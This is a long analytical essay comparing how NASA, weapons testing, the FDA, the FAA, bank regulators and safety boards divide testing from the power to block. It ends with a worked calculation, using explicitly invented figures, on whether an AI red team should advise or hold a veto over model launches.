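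O'Connor and Scolese wanted NASA to redesign the ramps first. O'Connor thought the danger to the shuttle was only just unacceptable, but he was not sure astronauts could repair a bad hole in its heat shield well enough to fly it home. Griffin doubted the rating. The shuttle had flown 114 times with these ramps and had never been lost because of them, and the models predicted more trouble than the flights had shown. A new design could also be worse, as one had been in a wind tunnel. Bill Gerstenmaier, who ran NASA's space operations, added that the engineers did not understand why the foam came off and needed flight data to design a better ramp.

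Griffin also argued that losing the shuttle need not mean losing the crew. Foam might make the return to Earth unsafe, but it would not stop the shuttle from reaching orbit. The crew could inspect the damage, move into the International Space Station and wait for a rescue. The station could support them for about 82 days, and NASA expected to have a second shuttle ready in less than 50. O'Connor accepted this argument, though he admitted that sending a rescue shuttle with the same ramps would be a difficult decision.

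Finally, the government planned to retire the shuttle in 2010, and Griffin wanted to finish the station before then. If NASA waited too long, he said, it might have to fly six missions in the last year. Scolese and O'Connor had to judge this flight, while he had to consider the whole programme. He thought that if any objection could stop a flight, an administrator would have nothing to do except "make sure that no one is unhappy".

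The rating can be reconciled with Griffin's flight record because "probable" meant probable over about 100 flights. If the ramps had a 1 per cent chance of destroying the shuttle on each flight, the chance of at least one such loss would be 63 per cent over 100 flights (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), but only 16 per cent over the 17 or so that NASA still planned. At that level of risk, a run of 114 flights without such a loss would happen 32 per cent of the time, so Griffin's record could not rule it out. The record was evidence against much higher risks, since at 3 per cent per flight such a run would happen only about 3 per cent of the time.

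Neither official used the remaining route of appeal. Harwood (2006), in *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew*, reported that both men crossed out the words "I concur with proceeding with this mission" on the certificate of flight readiness. Scolese wrote that he remained no-go because NASA might lose the shuttle, but that he would not appeal because the crew could shelter in the station. O'Connor wrote a similar note but added that he concurred with proceeding. He later told reporters that a dissent would normally lead to a second review at a higher level. Griffin had attended the first review and accepted the risk there, so the matter had already reached the top. They could still have appealed to him privately, according to Fox News' *NASA Safety Chief Comes Out Against Discovery Launch*. O'Connor and Hale told reporters that they could not remember an earlier launch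 over the safety office's objections.

In a NASA statement (2006), the two officials repeated that the ramps needed a redesign but said they expected the crew to return safely. Discovery took off on 4 July and landed safely on 17 July. The next shuttle mission had passed its own flight readiness review by 15 August, according to *STS-115 Lightning Hot Seat* (Kummer and Stevens, 2016).

Griffin's decision has to be judged on what he knew in June, because the safe landing is very weak evidence about who was right. Discovery would return 99 per cent of the time if the chance of losing the shuttle was 1 in 100, and still 90 per cent of the time if it was 1 in 10, a risk that hardly anyone would accept. One success is therefore only 1.1 times as likely under the lower risk as under the higher one. The flight also did not test Griffin's main argument about the crew, because nobody needed rescuing.

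On that basis, the decision to launch STS-121 compares well with the decision to launch Challenger. Griffin heard the objections directly, answered them in public and had a plan for the crew if he was wrong. The objectors also left a signed record. But O'Connor and Scolese were unusually easy to overrule, because both thought the risk to the crew was acceptable and O'Connor said he had voted no-go partly to make sure the decision went to the highest level. We can't tell from STS-121 what would have happened if they had believed the astronauts were likely to die.

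### The range safety officer

Unlike Scolese and O'Connor, a range safety officer can end a flight without asking the mission's managers. The officer works for the launch range and protects people on the ground, who have not agreed to take part in the mission. If a rocket crosses limits set before launch, the officer can destroy it by radio. When Challenger broke apart, its two boosters kept flying, and an Air Force range safety officer blew them up. A few seconds' delay can determine where a rocket comes down, and managers who have spent years on a mission may be slow to give it up.

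Range staff can also intervene before lift-off. Under the shuttle's countdown rules, range safety and cargo staff had a hold switch that worked until 10 seconds before launch. Pressing it stopped the countdown at the next planned hold point, and the rules did not require the test director's agreement.

The officer has strong authority, but only over whether a rocket endangers the public, and has no say in whether the mission is worth the risk to its crew. Like a rule-based stop for an AI release, this authority depends on limits that people can agree on in advance and measure in time to act. There was no such limit for the ice-frost ramps. NASA's engineers had argued for about six weeks over which risk category the ramps belonged in, and Griffin still disagreed with the answer.

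## Who tests and who decides in weapons buying, medicine, aviation and banking

Few industries let one person both find a danger and act on it, as a range safety officer can. When the US government buys a weapon, approves a drug, certifies an airliner or supervises a bank, the people who look for flaws usually report to someone else, who makes the decision. Their power to block it depends on what that person must do with their report.

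### Weapons: a report that must exist before the big order

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, according to Breaking Defense (2025). In an operational test, ordinary troops use a weapon in conditions close to combat. The armed services run these tests, and the Director, a Pentagon official, oversees them and reports on the results.

The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* gives the Director control over the test. Nobody may start the operational test of a major weapon until the Director has approved the plan and its funding in writing. The Director also decides how many of the weapons the testers get. The manufacturer's employees may not help run the test unless they would also support the weapon in combat. A computer simulation does not count as a test.

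The Director has less power over the purchase. Manufacturers first build a weapon in small batches, which the Pentagon calls low-rate initial production. The Pentagon may not make a final decision to go beyond that stage until the Director has reported whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The Director sends identical reports to the Secretary of Defense and the defence committees of Congress, and the Secretary may attach comments. A separate rule in the U.S. Code requires a similar test and report on whether new missiles and munitions are lethal enough.

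This is a procedural hold. The Secretary can order a weapon in bulk the day after the Director concludes that it doesn't work, without giving a reason. But the committees that vote on the funding will have read the Director's conclusion, which the Secretary cannot edit beforehand.

The hold also comes late. Lockheed Martin had already delivered nearly 1,000 F-35 fighters by March 2024, when the Pentagon approved full-rate production. If the Pentagon puts a weapon into operational use or releases money to buy it before the final decision, the Director only has to report as soon as practicable afterwards.

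On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's operational testing office. In his memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), he cited an internal review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions". He argued that these slowed the delivery of the best systems to the troops. He limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, put its senior civilian leaders on leave, ended contractor support within seven days and appointed a new acting director. He claimed the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

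According to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by GAO, the auditors who work for Congress, the office had 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. The cyber assessment programme was back to nine of its 10 posts, while the land warfare group had five of its original 19. Cutting 59 posts would have to save about $5 million per post to reach the claimed $300 million, so most of that saving must come from elsewhere, probably the contractors.

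The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 and 173 in 2025. GAO attributes the decline to several factors, so the staff cuts may explain only part of it. GAO also asks whether Congress should explicitly require the office to oversee programmes outside the major category, such as classified ones.

Hegseth's staff cuts did not change the Director's legal powers. The Pentagon still needs the Director's report before full-rate production, but even a thin report meets that requirement. The law sets no deadline for the report, so a smaller staff could fall behind and delay the purchases Hegseth wanted to speed up.

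### Medicine: committees that watch, advise and vote

A drug company may not sell a new drug in the United States without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so it cannot ignore the agency the way a Secretary of Defense can ignore the Director. The company designs and pays for the trials. FDA reviewers, including doctors and statisticians, then examine the data and judge whether there is substantial evidence that the drug works and whether its benefits justify its risks.

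The amount of evidence the FDA expects can change. For decades it generally expected two convincing trials. In February 2026 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, announced in a two-page journal article that one would be the default for most drugs. *FDA Leadership Upheaval* (2026), a note to clients from the law firm Skadden, notes that he issued no formal guidance or rule. Makary and his co-author have since left the agency, and Skadden thinks it may go back to two. The firm suggests that companies get the FDA's agreement at a formal meeting.

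Because patients and researchers usually don't know who is receiving the drug, a company running a large trial often appoints a data monitoring committee of outside doctors and statisticians who can see the results for each group. The committee compares the groups at planned intervals during the trial, normally against stopping limits the company set before it began, and recommends that the trial continue, change or stop. The company makes the decision, but if it carried on after a warning of harm, it would have to defend itself to the FDA and the hospitals' ethics boards. The committee therefore has more influence than its advisory status suggests.

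Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab passed through every stage of this system. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials, Study 301 and Study 302, because an interim analysis by the monitoring committee indicated that they were unlikely to succeed. After analysing more of the data, Biogen concluded that a high dose had slowed patients' decline in Study 302, though not in Study 301, and applied for approval. Either the stopping rule had ended a trial of a drug that worked, or the good result in Study 302 was due to chance.

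FDA staff disagreed about aducanumab. Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say* describes the agency's statistical review as critical and its neurological review as glowing. In November 2020, the FDA consulted an advisory committee of outside experts. The committee voted 8 to 1 that Study 302, considered on its own, did not provide strong evidence that the drug worked, according to NeurologyLive's *Aducanumab approval not recommended by FDA advisory committee*. Members were last asked whether Study 302 could serve as the primary evidence after considering all the trials. Ten voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

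On 7 June 2021, the FDA approved the drug anyway. Dunn (2021), in *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease*, a memo to the committee's chairman, explained that the agency had switched to accelerated approval. This route allows a drug for a serious disease onto the market based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for how patients fare. Aducanumab reduced plaques of a protein called amyloid in the brain, and the FDA considered this reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Dunn, who headed the FDA's neuroscience office, acknowledged that the committee had not directly discussed accelerated approval.

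The FDA could fairly say that it had asked a new question rather than rejected the committee's answer to the old one. The committee had been less negative about the drug's effect on the disease's biology. *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab*, published by RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that five members saw strong evidence of such an effect and six were uncertain. But the approval also depended on the inference that reducing plaque would slow decline, and the committee never voted on that. Advisers have little influence when the agency making the decision can change the test after hearing their advice.

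Accelerated approval also required Biogen to run another trial to confirm the drug's benefit. In January 2024 the company announced it would abandon the drug and end that trial, so the trial will not show who was right.

### How often the FDA follows its advisers

Federal regulations give the FDA commissioner "sole discretion" over any matter that an advisory committee considers (FindLaw, *Purpose of proceedings before an advisory committee*). In practice, the FDA usually follows the committees' votes. *Association of Advisory Committee votes with US FDA* (Wonder, 2023) summarises a study of 409 meetings between 2010 and 2021, in which 88 per cent of the agency's actions matched the committee's vote.

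That figure can't show how much influence the committees had, since the FDA's staff look at the same data and would often reach the same conclusion without a committee. Negative votes are more informative. Daval, one of the researchers, told a conference that the FDA had declined to approve 67 per cent of drugs that received a negative vote, according to AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened*. The FDA approved the other third, but that share overstates how often it rejected the advice. In RAPS's *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations, study say*, the researchers caution that many of these approvals came years after the vote, when new evidence may have emerged.

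The FDA can also avoid unwelcome advice simply by not asking its advisory committees for it. Daval's group found that the number of committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to eight in 2021. About half of new drugs went before a committee in 2010, but only 6 per cent did in 2021. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, opposed committee votes on approval. "That decision should be made by full-time civil servants," he said in 2023. The newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills criticised his remarks and supports voting because it puts each member's overall view on the record after a long discussion.

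Civil servants at the FDA have recently lost some of their control over approvals. Agency scientists and their immediate supervisors used to make nearly all approval decisions, according to the Star Tribune's *Takeaways from the AP's report on turmoil*. Under a new fast-track programme, a committee of senior officials voted on approval and the reviewers had no vote. AgencyIQ's *More FDA leaders are departing* reports that the agency later narrowed the committee's role.

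Senior officials also blocked or restricted products that reviewers were more willing to accept. In 2025 Vinay Prasad, who ran the FDA's vaccine centre, limited Novavax's COVID-19 vaccine to people aged 65 and older and others at risk of severe disease. CBS News' *RFK Jr.'s FDA officials overrode career staff to limit COVID shots*, citing a memo the agency released, reports that he disagreed with the reviewers. He later overruled staff on Moderna's influenza vaccine and a treatment for Huntington's disease, according to RAPS (2026). BioSpace's *FDA’s Circle of Trust Is Shrinking, Making Many Decisions Feel Like ‘Fiat’* reports that he personally sent Moderna the letter refusing to begin a review.

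Prasad's memo on Novavax at least let outsiders compare his reasons with the reviewers'. Tracy Beth Høeg apparently left no such record when, as acting head of the FDA's drug centre, she blocked an approval for the diabetes drug Tzield. Her successor wrote that she had repeatedly overruled career scientists and failed to document the evidence for her decisions, according to BioCentury's *Memo details Høeg’s role in blocking Tzield approval* (2026). He had his own reasons to distance himself from her, but if she left no written reasons, outsiders cannot check whether she had caught a flaw that the reviewers missed.

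### Aviation: a gatekeeper that borrows the builder's staff

The FDA employs its reviewers, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies partly on people who work for the manufacturer. Before airlines can carry passengers in a new type of airliner, the FAA must certify that the design meets published safety standards. The manufacturer does most of the testing, FAA pilots fly some of the tests, and the agency checks that the results show compliance. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check everything, so the law lets it authorise a manufacturer's employees to make many of the compliance findings on its behalf. Boeing pays such employees, but in this role they are supposed to act for the FAA.

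The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017 with an automatic system, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing assumed that if the sensor failed, pilots would recognise the problem and react within about four seconds. In September 2020, the transport committee of the US House of Representatives reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had considered the result catastrophic. Some Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of this, but Boeing did not tell the FAA.

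Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It issued instructions to pilots and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, by which time China, the European Union and several other authorities had done so.

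The FAA had the power to block the Boeing 737 MAX from the beginning. Boeing's test pilot found the danger years before certification, but his result never reached the people who could act on it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the FAA had formal authority but lacked the information it needed for real authority. The problem changed after the first crash, when the FAA had the risk estimate but chose to wait.

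Conflicts of interest made the first failure more likely. The House committee obtained a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA, in which 39 per cent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. The committee also described cases in which FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own engineers, including one about protecting the MAX's rudder cables. Under a law Congress passed in December 2020, the FAA must now approve the people a manufacturer selects for this work, and it must check the assumptions about pilots' behaviour before it delegates the assessment of critical systems. Delegation continues because Congress did not give the agency enough staff to do without it.

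### Banking: from a power to reject to a principle

Banks use statistical models to estimate, for example, how many borrowers will default. Specialists called model validators test models that other people built. Most validators work for the bank, so the bank both runs the test and decides what to do about the results.

US regulators used to recommend that banks' model validators have real power. Joint guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2011), which supervises national banks, said that if validation revealed significant deficiencies, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until they were fixed. If they were too severe to fix, the bank should reject the model. Risk-control staff should have the authority to restrict a model's use, and could grant temporary exceptions with deadlines and limits.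 The guidance also suggested judging the validators' influence by whether the bank had changed models because of their work.

This was formally only guidance, but bank examiners had long treated it as legally binding, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

In April 2026 the regulators replaced it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) covers mostly banks with over $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. Validation "generally occurs prior to a model's first use", but an urgent business need may justify using the model first, with closer monitoring or limits on its use. The regulators still want objective experts to challenge models and to have enough standing in the bank to bring about changes. But the section on roles no longer recommends that control staff have authority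 to restrict a model.

The new guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators call novel and rapidly evolving, so banks must work out their own controls for them. A bank therefore has less official advice on validating a chatbot than on validating a formula that predicts mortgage defaults. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces a plan to ask for public comment on how banks use generative AI and AI agents.

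Outside the bank, supervisors have a range of powers, which a rule from August 2026 defines more narrowly. OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) describes them:

| Supervisor's response | When it applies | What the bank must do |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisory observation | A weakness too small for the stronger responses | Nothing; the bank decides |
| Other violation | A breach of law that does not lead to a stronger response | Correct the breach if the supervisor requires it |
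| Matter requiring attention | An imprudent practice that has caused material financial harm or could reasonably be expected to, or a breach of banking law | Correct the problem |
| Enforcement action for an unsafe or unsound practice | An imprudent practice that has caused material financial harm or is likely to | Obey the terms of the action |

The rule takes effect on 2 November 2026, as Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026) reports. It binds the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits. The Federal Reserve did not join them but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

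The OCC wants examiners to focus on material financial risks and spend less time on policies, process and documentation. There is a reasonable case for this, since examiners who can hold up a bank's work over missing paperwork will raise many false alarms. But when a bank ignores its model validators, the failure is only one of process until the model loses money. Under the new rule, a bank could use a model against its validators' advice and receive no more than an observation, unless examiners could show that serious financial harm was foreseeable.

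### Information security: somebody must sign for the risk

US government agencies have a similar arrangement for their computer systems, but one named person must accept the risk. Under NIST's risk management framework, an agency selects security controls, such as encryption and limits on who can log in, based on how much damage a breach could do. An assessor then tests whether the controls work and writes a report. For the most sensitive systems, the tests include attempts to break in, sometimes by a red team.

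The report goes to the authorising official, a senior manager who can approve the system for operation, approve it with conditions or refuse. Staff may prepare the decision, but the official must make and sign it personally. The assessor has no veto, and a system with known weaknesses can go into service if the official accepts them. The agency lists the remaining weaknesses in a plan, with dates for fixing them.

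The official's signature leaves a record, as a comply-or-explain rule does. But the official often runs the part of the agency that needs the system, and is then more like a commander hearing from a red team than like the FDA judging someone else's drug.

### Safety boards that must get an answer

Two US safety boards cannot block decisions themselves but can require a cabinet member to answer them. One of them, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates transport accidents but cannot ground aircraft or write regulations. When it sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes the FAA, the Secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and explain any refusal. In September 2019 the board sent the FAA seven recommendations arising from the 737 MAX crashes, mostly about manufacturers' assumptions about how pilots will respond.

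The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board oversees the sites where the Department of Energy builds and maintains nuclear weapons. The Secretary of Energy normally has 45 days to accept or reject its recommendations. If the Secretary rejects one, the board can reaffirm it, and the Secretary must then make a final decision and publish the reasons. If the board finds an imminent or severe threat to public health and safety, it also sends its recommendation to the President.

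Both are forms of "comply or explain", and they give an adviser more say than the aducanumab committee had. Dunn wrote to the committee's chairman to explain the approval, but only on the day the FDA granted it, when the members could no longer respond to the new argument. The nuclear board gets to comment again before the decision is final. This takes months, which is tolerable for a plant that has been running for decades but would be too slow for a product four days from release.

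### Where the power to block usually sits

| Field | Who tests | Who holds the gate | What opens it | Who can overrule the testers or gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | The armed services, under the Director's oversight | The Secretary of Defense and senior buying officials | A finished test and the Director's report, whatever its verdict | The Secretary can disregard the verdict |
| Drugs | The company, with a monitoring committee | The FDA | Substantial evidence that the drug works, and benefits that justify its risks | Senior FDA officials |
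| Airliners | The manufacturer and some FAA pilots | The FAA, partly through the manufacturer's employees | Compliance with published standards | Senior FAA managers |
| Bank models | Validators who did not build the model | The bank's management | Validation, usually before first use | Management; supervisors can step in over financial harm |
| Government computer systems | An assessor, sometimes with a red team | The authorising official | The official's judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable | The head of the agency |
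| Transport accidents and nuclear weapons sites | A safety board investigates | The board has no gate | The Secretary must answer the board | The Secretary can refuse, with reasons |

In all of these fields, the power to block a product or system usually belongs to someone other than the people who look for its flaws. Red teams have no veto in any of them. They appear only in the row for computer systems, where they inform an official who decides.

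It is less clear whether gatekeepers apply criteria fixed in advance. The FDA and the FAA do, and so does a NASA launch team in the last minutes of a countdown. The Pentagon must wait for a report, but no particular result determines its decision. An authorising official checks a list of controls, then uses judgement about the gaps. Even a standard written into law leaves some choice, as when the FDA moved aducanumab to another approval route.

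This pattern shows how lawmakers and regulators, most of them American, have divided the work. It is weak evidence about which division works best, because nobody has run the same industry both ways. Separate gatekeepers also approved the 737 MAX and aducanumab, so separation doesn't guarantee a sound decision.

There are exceptions to this pattern. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can veto test plans, but not weapons. Under the 2011 banking guidance, the control staff who managed validation could restrict a model's use themselves. Aviation departs from the pattern in the other direction, because the regulator delegates part of the approval decision to the company that built the aircraft.

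FDA reviewers are the most important exception. They look for flaws in a company's evidence, sometimes by reanalysing its data, and have traditionally also decided whether to approve the drug, which is close to giving testers a veto. But they work for a public agency with no stake in the drug's sales, they apply a legal standard, and they mostly examine trials that others have run. A company whose drug is rejected can also submit another trial.

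## Choosing between advice and a veto: a worked calculation

When evidence from other industries is unclear, a calculation can show what would have to be true for a veto to help. It requires estimates of how often products have serious flaws, how often the red team is right, and how much harm each kind of mistake does. The figures in this example are invented, and a company would have to replace them with its own.

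### The rule for holding a launch

Let *p* be the probability that a new AI model has a serious flaw, *H* the harm the flaw would do after launch, and *D* the loss from holding the launch until engineers have found and fixed it. *D* includes lost sales and whatever good the model would have done in the meantime. Launching has an expected loss of *pH*, while holding has a loss of *D* whether or not the flaw is there. The company should therefore hold when *pH* > *D*, or equivalently when *p* > *D*/*H*.

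*Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) uses the same kind of cutoff for a manager deciding whether to accept a project of unknown quality. In the paper's terms, launching a sound model gains *D* compared with holding it, and launching a flawed one loses *H* − *D*. The manager should refuse when *p*(*H* − *D*) > (1 − *p*)*D*, which simplifies to *pH* > *D*.

Suppose that *H* is 100 and *D* is 10, in a common unit such as millions of dollars, and that one in ten of the company's models has a serious flaw before testing. Without a red team, launching and holding both have an expected loss of 10, so neither is better. Only the red team's evidence can bring the expected loss below 10.

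The red team catches 70 per cent of serious flaws and raises a false alarm on 20 per cent of sound models. A company can learn these rates only by tracking its testers' results. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are seriously flawed and 900 are sound. The team raises 70 correct alarms and 180 false ones, so the chance of a serious flaw after an alarm is 70 in 250, or 28 per cent. It gives clean reports on the other 750 models, 30 of which are flawed, so the chance after a clean report is 4 per cent.

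The company should hold after an alarm, because the expected harm from launching is 28 and holding costs 10. It should launch after a clean report, because the expected harm is then only 4. The alarm justifies a hold even though it is wrong 72 per cent of the time, so a chief executive may be wrong to ignore her red team's warnings even if most of them come to nothing.

### Who makes the decision

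A calibrated gatekeeper, one who counts harm and delay at their full value, follows this policy. The gatekeeper stops a quarter of launches, with a loss of 10 each, and lets the rest go ahead, with an expected harm of 4 each. The expected loss per launch is therefore 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 4 = 5.5.

A chief executive may not bear all of the harm, since much of it falls on people outside the company. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a model of AI release, Commey (2026) defines a laboratory's payoff as its profit minus the share of the harm that it internalises. Suppose the chief executive's share is a quarter. After an alarm she expects to lose 7 by launching (0.28 × 25) and 10 by holding, so she launches. Although her testers are honest and she understands them, she launches every model, and the expected loss to everyone together is 10, the same as without a red team.

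A tester with a veto might count harm at three times its actual size, perhaps because people will blame him for a miss while someone else bears the loss from a delay. Even after a clean report, he would put the expected harm at 12 (0.04 × 300), which is more than the loss of 10 from holding the launch. He would therefore stop every launch, and the expected loss would again be 10.

Neither of them needs to change much. The chief executive would hold the launch after an alarm if she bore more than 36 per cent of the harm, and the tester would allow a launch after a clean report if he counted harm less than 2.5 times over. Anyone between those limits makes the same decisions as the calibrated gatekeeper, so a company can tolerate a fair amount of bias in the person it chooses. A comply-or-explain rule might also be enough. If signing her reasons exposes the chief executive to lawsuits that raise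 her share from 25 to 40 per cent, she will hold the launch after an alarm and still keep the decision. If her share is 5 per cent, a signature probably won't raise it far enough.

### A temporary hold and a second test

Suppose that an alarm triggers a temporary hold costing 2, during which a second team runs a better test. This test catches 90 per cent of serious flaws and raises false alarms on 10 per cent of sound models. The second team also raises an alarm in 32.4 per cent of holds, and the chance of a serious flaw is then 78 per cent. If the second team finds nothing, the chance falls to about 4 per cent.

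A calibrated gatekeeper holds after two alarms and otherwise launches. After the first alarm, the expected loss is 8.04: 2 from the temporary hold, 3.24 from the longer holds that sometimes follow, and 2.8 from flaws that the second test misses. This is less than the expected loss of 10 from an immediate long hold. Over all launches, the expected loss falls from 5.5 to about 5.0.

| Who decides | When the launch goes ahead | Expected loss |
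|---|---|---|
| Chief executive who bears a quarter of the harm | Always | 10 |
| Tester with a veto who counts harm three times over | Never | 10 |
| Calibrated gatekeeper, one test | After a clean report | 5.5 |
| Calibrated gatekeeper, temporary hold and second test after an alarm | After a clean report from either team | 5.0 |

The improvement is small, but the temporary hold has a larger advantage when the person making the final decision is not calibrated. Suppose a chief executive bears only 15 per cent of the harm. After one alarm, she expects to lose 4.2 by launching and 5.7 by waiting for the second test, so she would launch if she had the choice. If the second test also raises an alarm, her expected loss from launching rises to 11.7, and she holds. The testers therefore only need the power to make her wait for the second test, and she can keep the final decision. If her share of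 the harm is below about 13 per cent, she launches despite both alarms, and the temporary hold only adds to the loss.

The tester who gives harm triple weight also does much less damage with a temporary hold than with a veto. He would hold every launch, even after a clean report. If a calibrated gatekeeper decides after the second test, the expected loss is 4.8, slightly lower than if the second test were run only after an alarm. At a cost of 2, a second test is just worth running even when the first found nothing.

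These results depend on the hold being short and the second test being independent. If the loss from the temporary hold is more than about 4, the company does better to go straight to a long hold after the first alarm. If the second team repeats the first team's method and gets the same answer every time, the delay provides no new information and the expected loss is 6.0, worse than with one test.

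### Releases that cannot be reversed

A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but it can't recall the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, once it has published them. Suppose a quick withdrawal would prevent 80 per cent of the harm, reducing *H* from 100 to 20, and publishing the weights would raise *H* from 100 to 300 because copies would stay in use after people knew about the flaw. The error rates and the cost of holding stay the same.

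| Harm from a serious flaw | Best policy after an alarm | Best policy after a clean report | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (easy to withdraw) | Launch | Launch | 2.0 |
| 100 (original example) | Run the second test | Run the second test | 4.8 |
| 300 (published weights) | Hold | Run the second test | 5.9 |

For the model that the company can easily withdraw, a gatekeeper who held the launch after every alarm would raise the expected loss from 2.0 to 3.1. Advice is enough in this case if somebody watches for trouble and can act on it. For published weights, a clean report from one team no longer justifies a launch, and the tester who counted harm three times over now has the right figure. The case for a veto is therefore much stronger when nobody can undo the launch.

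The harm in the formula should include only what a hold would prevent. Commey points out that withholding a model delays only people who can't get a similar one elsewhere. In his baseline, which he assumes rather than measures, sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and defenders take 1.43. After a year without a release, 61 per cent of these attackers and 50 per cent of the defenders would have a substitute. Opportunistic attackers have few other routes, so a release gives them nearly the full benefit of the model. A bypass that mainly helps amateurs may therefore be a better reason for a hold than one that mainly helps a foreign intelligence service.

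Waiting also has an option value, because a company that holds a model this month can still publish it next month but cannot undo publication. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish two ways to learn about a technology whose growth is irreversible. One is to increase its use, which risks spreading something dangerous, and the other is to wait, which delays the benefits. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a firm may expand the technology in each period and changes as evidence arrives.

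They prove that, in their model, this cap gives the best worst-case result when the regulator doesn't know what the firm has learned or how far its interests differ from society's. If the firm moves more slowly than the cap allows, it does so to keep the option of stopping, which also benefits society. A gatekeeper could do the same by allowing 1,000 vetted users at first and more after a month without trouble. But somebody has to know enough to set the cap. The proof also assumes that the firm, like society, prefers better outcomes to worse ones, even if it suffers less from the bad ones.

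A developer might instead argue for launching now and doing the safety research later, when stronger models can help with it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares different times for a learning period of fixed length. Postponing the period is worthwhile only when stronger models make the research more productive and knowledge gained earlier would have lost its value. Even then it may not be worthwhile, because models that come before the learning period lack its protection.

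### What power does to advice

The calculation so far assumes that the red team reports honestly. But a tester who wants a hold has a reason to exaggerate, and a chief executive who knows this has a reason to discount the tester's report. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyzed how a better-informed sender advises a receiver who wants something slightly different. The sender can credibly report only a range that contains the truth, and the ranges become narrower as the two sides' interests come closer. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected errors in the proof that such reports exist, but the theorem stands.

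Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, works through a numerical version. The danger is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and only the adviser knows the value. The chief executive wants a level of caution equal to the danger, and the adviser wants a level higher than that by a bias *b*. Each loses the square of the difference between the level chosen and the level he or she wants.

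Let the adviser's bias, *b*, be 0.1. If the chief executive believed every precise report, the adviser would report 0.6 whenever the danger was 0.5. She would learn to subtract 0.1, he would add more, and precise reports would become meaningless. Only two messages remain credible, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", and she responds to them with the midpoints, 0.15 and 0.65. When the danger is exactly 0.3, the adviser wants 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so he has no reason to lie about which side of 0.3 the danger is on. If *b* is 0.25 or more, no message is credible, so the advice is useless to her.

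An adviser exaggerates more when some readers take advice at face value. If half of his possible readers do so, then under Ottaviani's formula he reports a danger 0.2 higher than the truth, which is twice his bias. Experienced readers subtract the 0.2 and learn the truth, while the others are far too cautious.

The tester who counts harm three times over is an extreme case. If he can only advise and nobody can check his reports, he will raise an alarm every time. The chief executive then learns nothing, the chance of a flaw stays at 10 per cent, and the expected loss stays at 10, so taking away his veto has achieved nothing. Evidence that somebody else can check does help. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts the Crawford–Sobel approach with an older one in which people can withhold information but cannot lie about it. A bypass that engineers can reproduce is close to the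 older case, since the tester can't invent one.

#### Handing over the decision

A boss can avoid exaggeration by letting the expert decide. In Ottaviani's example, a biased expert with full control is always off by 0.1, and the boss's expected loss is 0.01. With advice alone it is 0.031, because the expert's two vague messages leave out most of what the expert knows. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) shows more generally that a boss does better to delegate than to ask for advice unless the conflict of interest is large compared with her own uncertainty. He also finds that keeping the right to veto usually makes her worse off, except when the conflict is extreme. These results seem to be a good argument for giving a well-informed red team control over launches, with no override.

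The argument for delegation is weaker than it looks, because the boss in these models chooses from a continuous scale, while a launch is usually a choice between yes and no. Garfagnini and colleagues show that with only two options, an expert's recommendation gives the same result as delegation when the expert's bias is small. When the bias is large, advice is better because the boss can ignore it. Their expert leans towards acceptance, like a product team, but the model also describes an overcautious tester if "launch" and "hold" are swapped.

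Their case for advice is even stronger when the boss has information of her own. A chief executive may know, for instance, that another safeguard would catch the same misuse. An adviser can tell her that a model is sound, doubtful or flawed, and she can combine "doubtful" with what she knows, whereas an expert with control decides alone. Requiring both the boss and the product team to approve is worse than asking the team for advice, because the team approves more readily when its approval matters only if she approves too.

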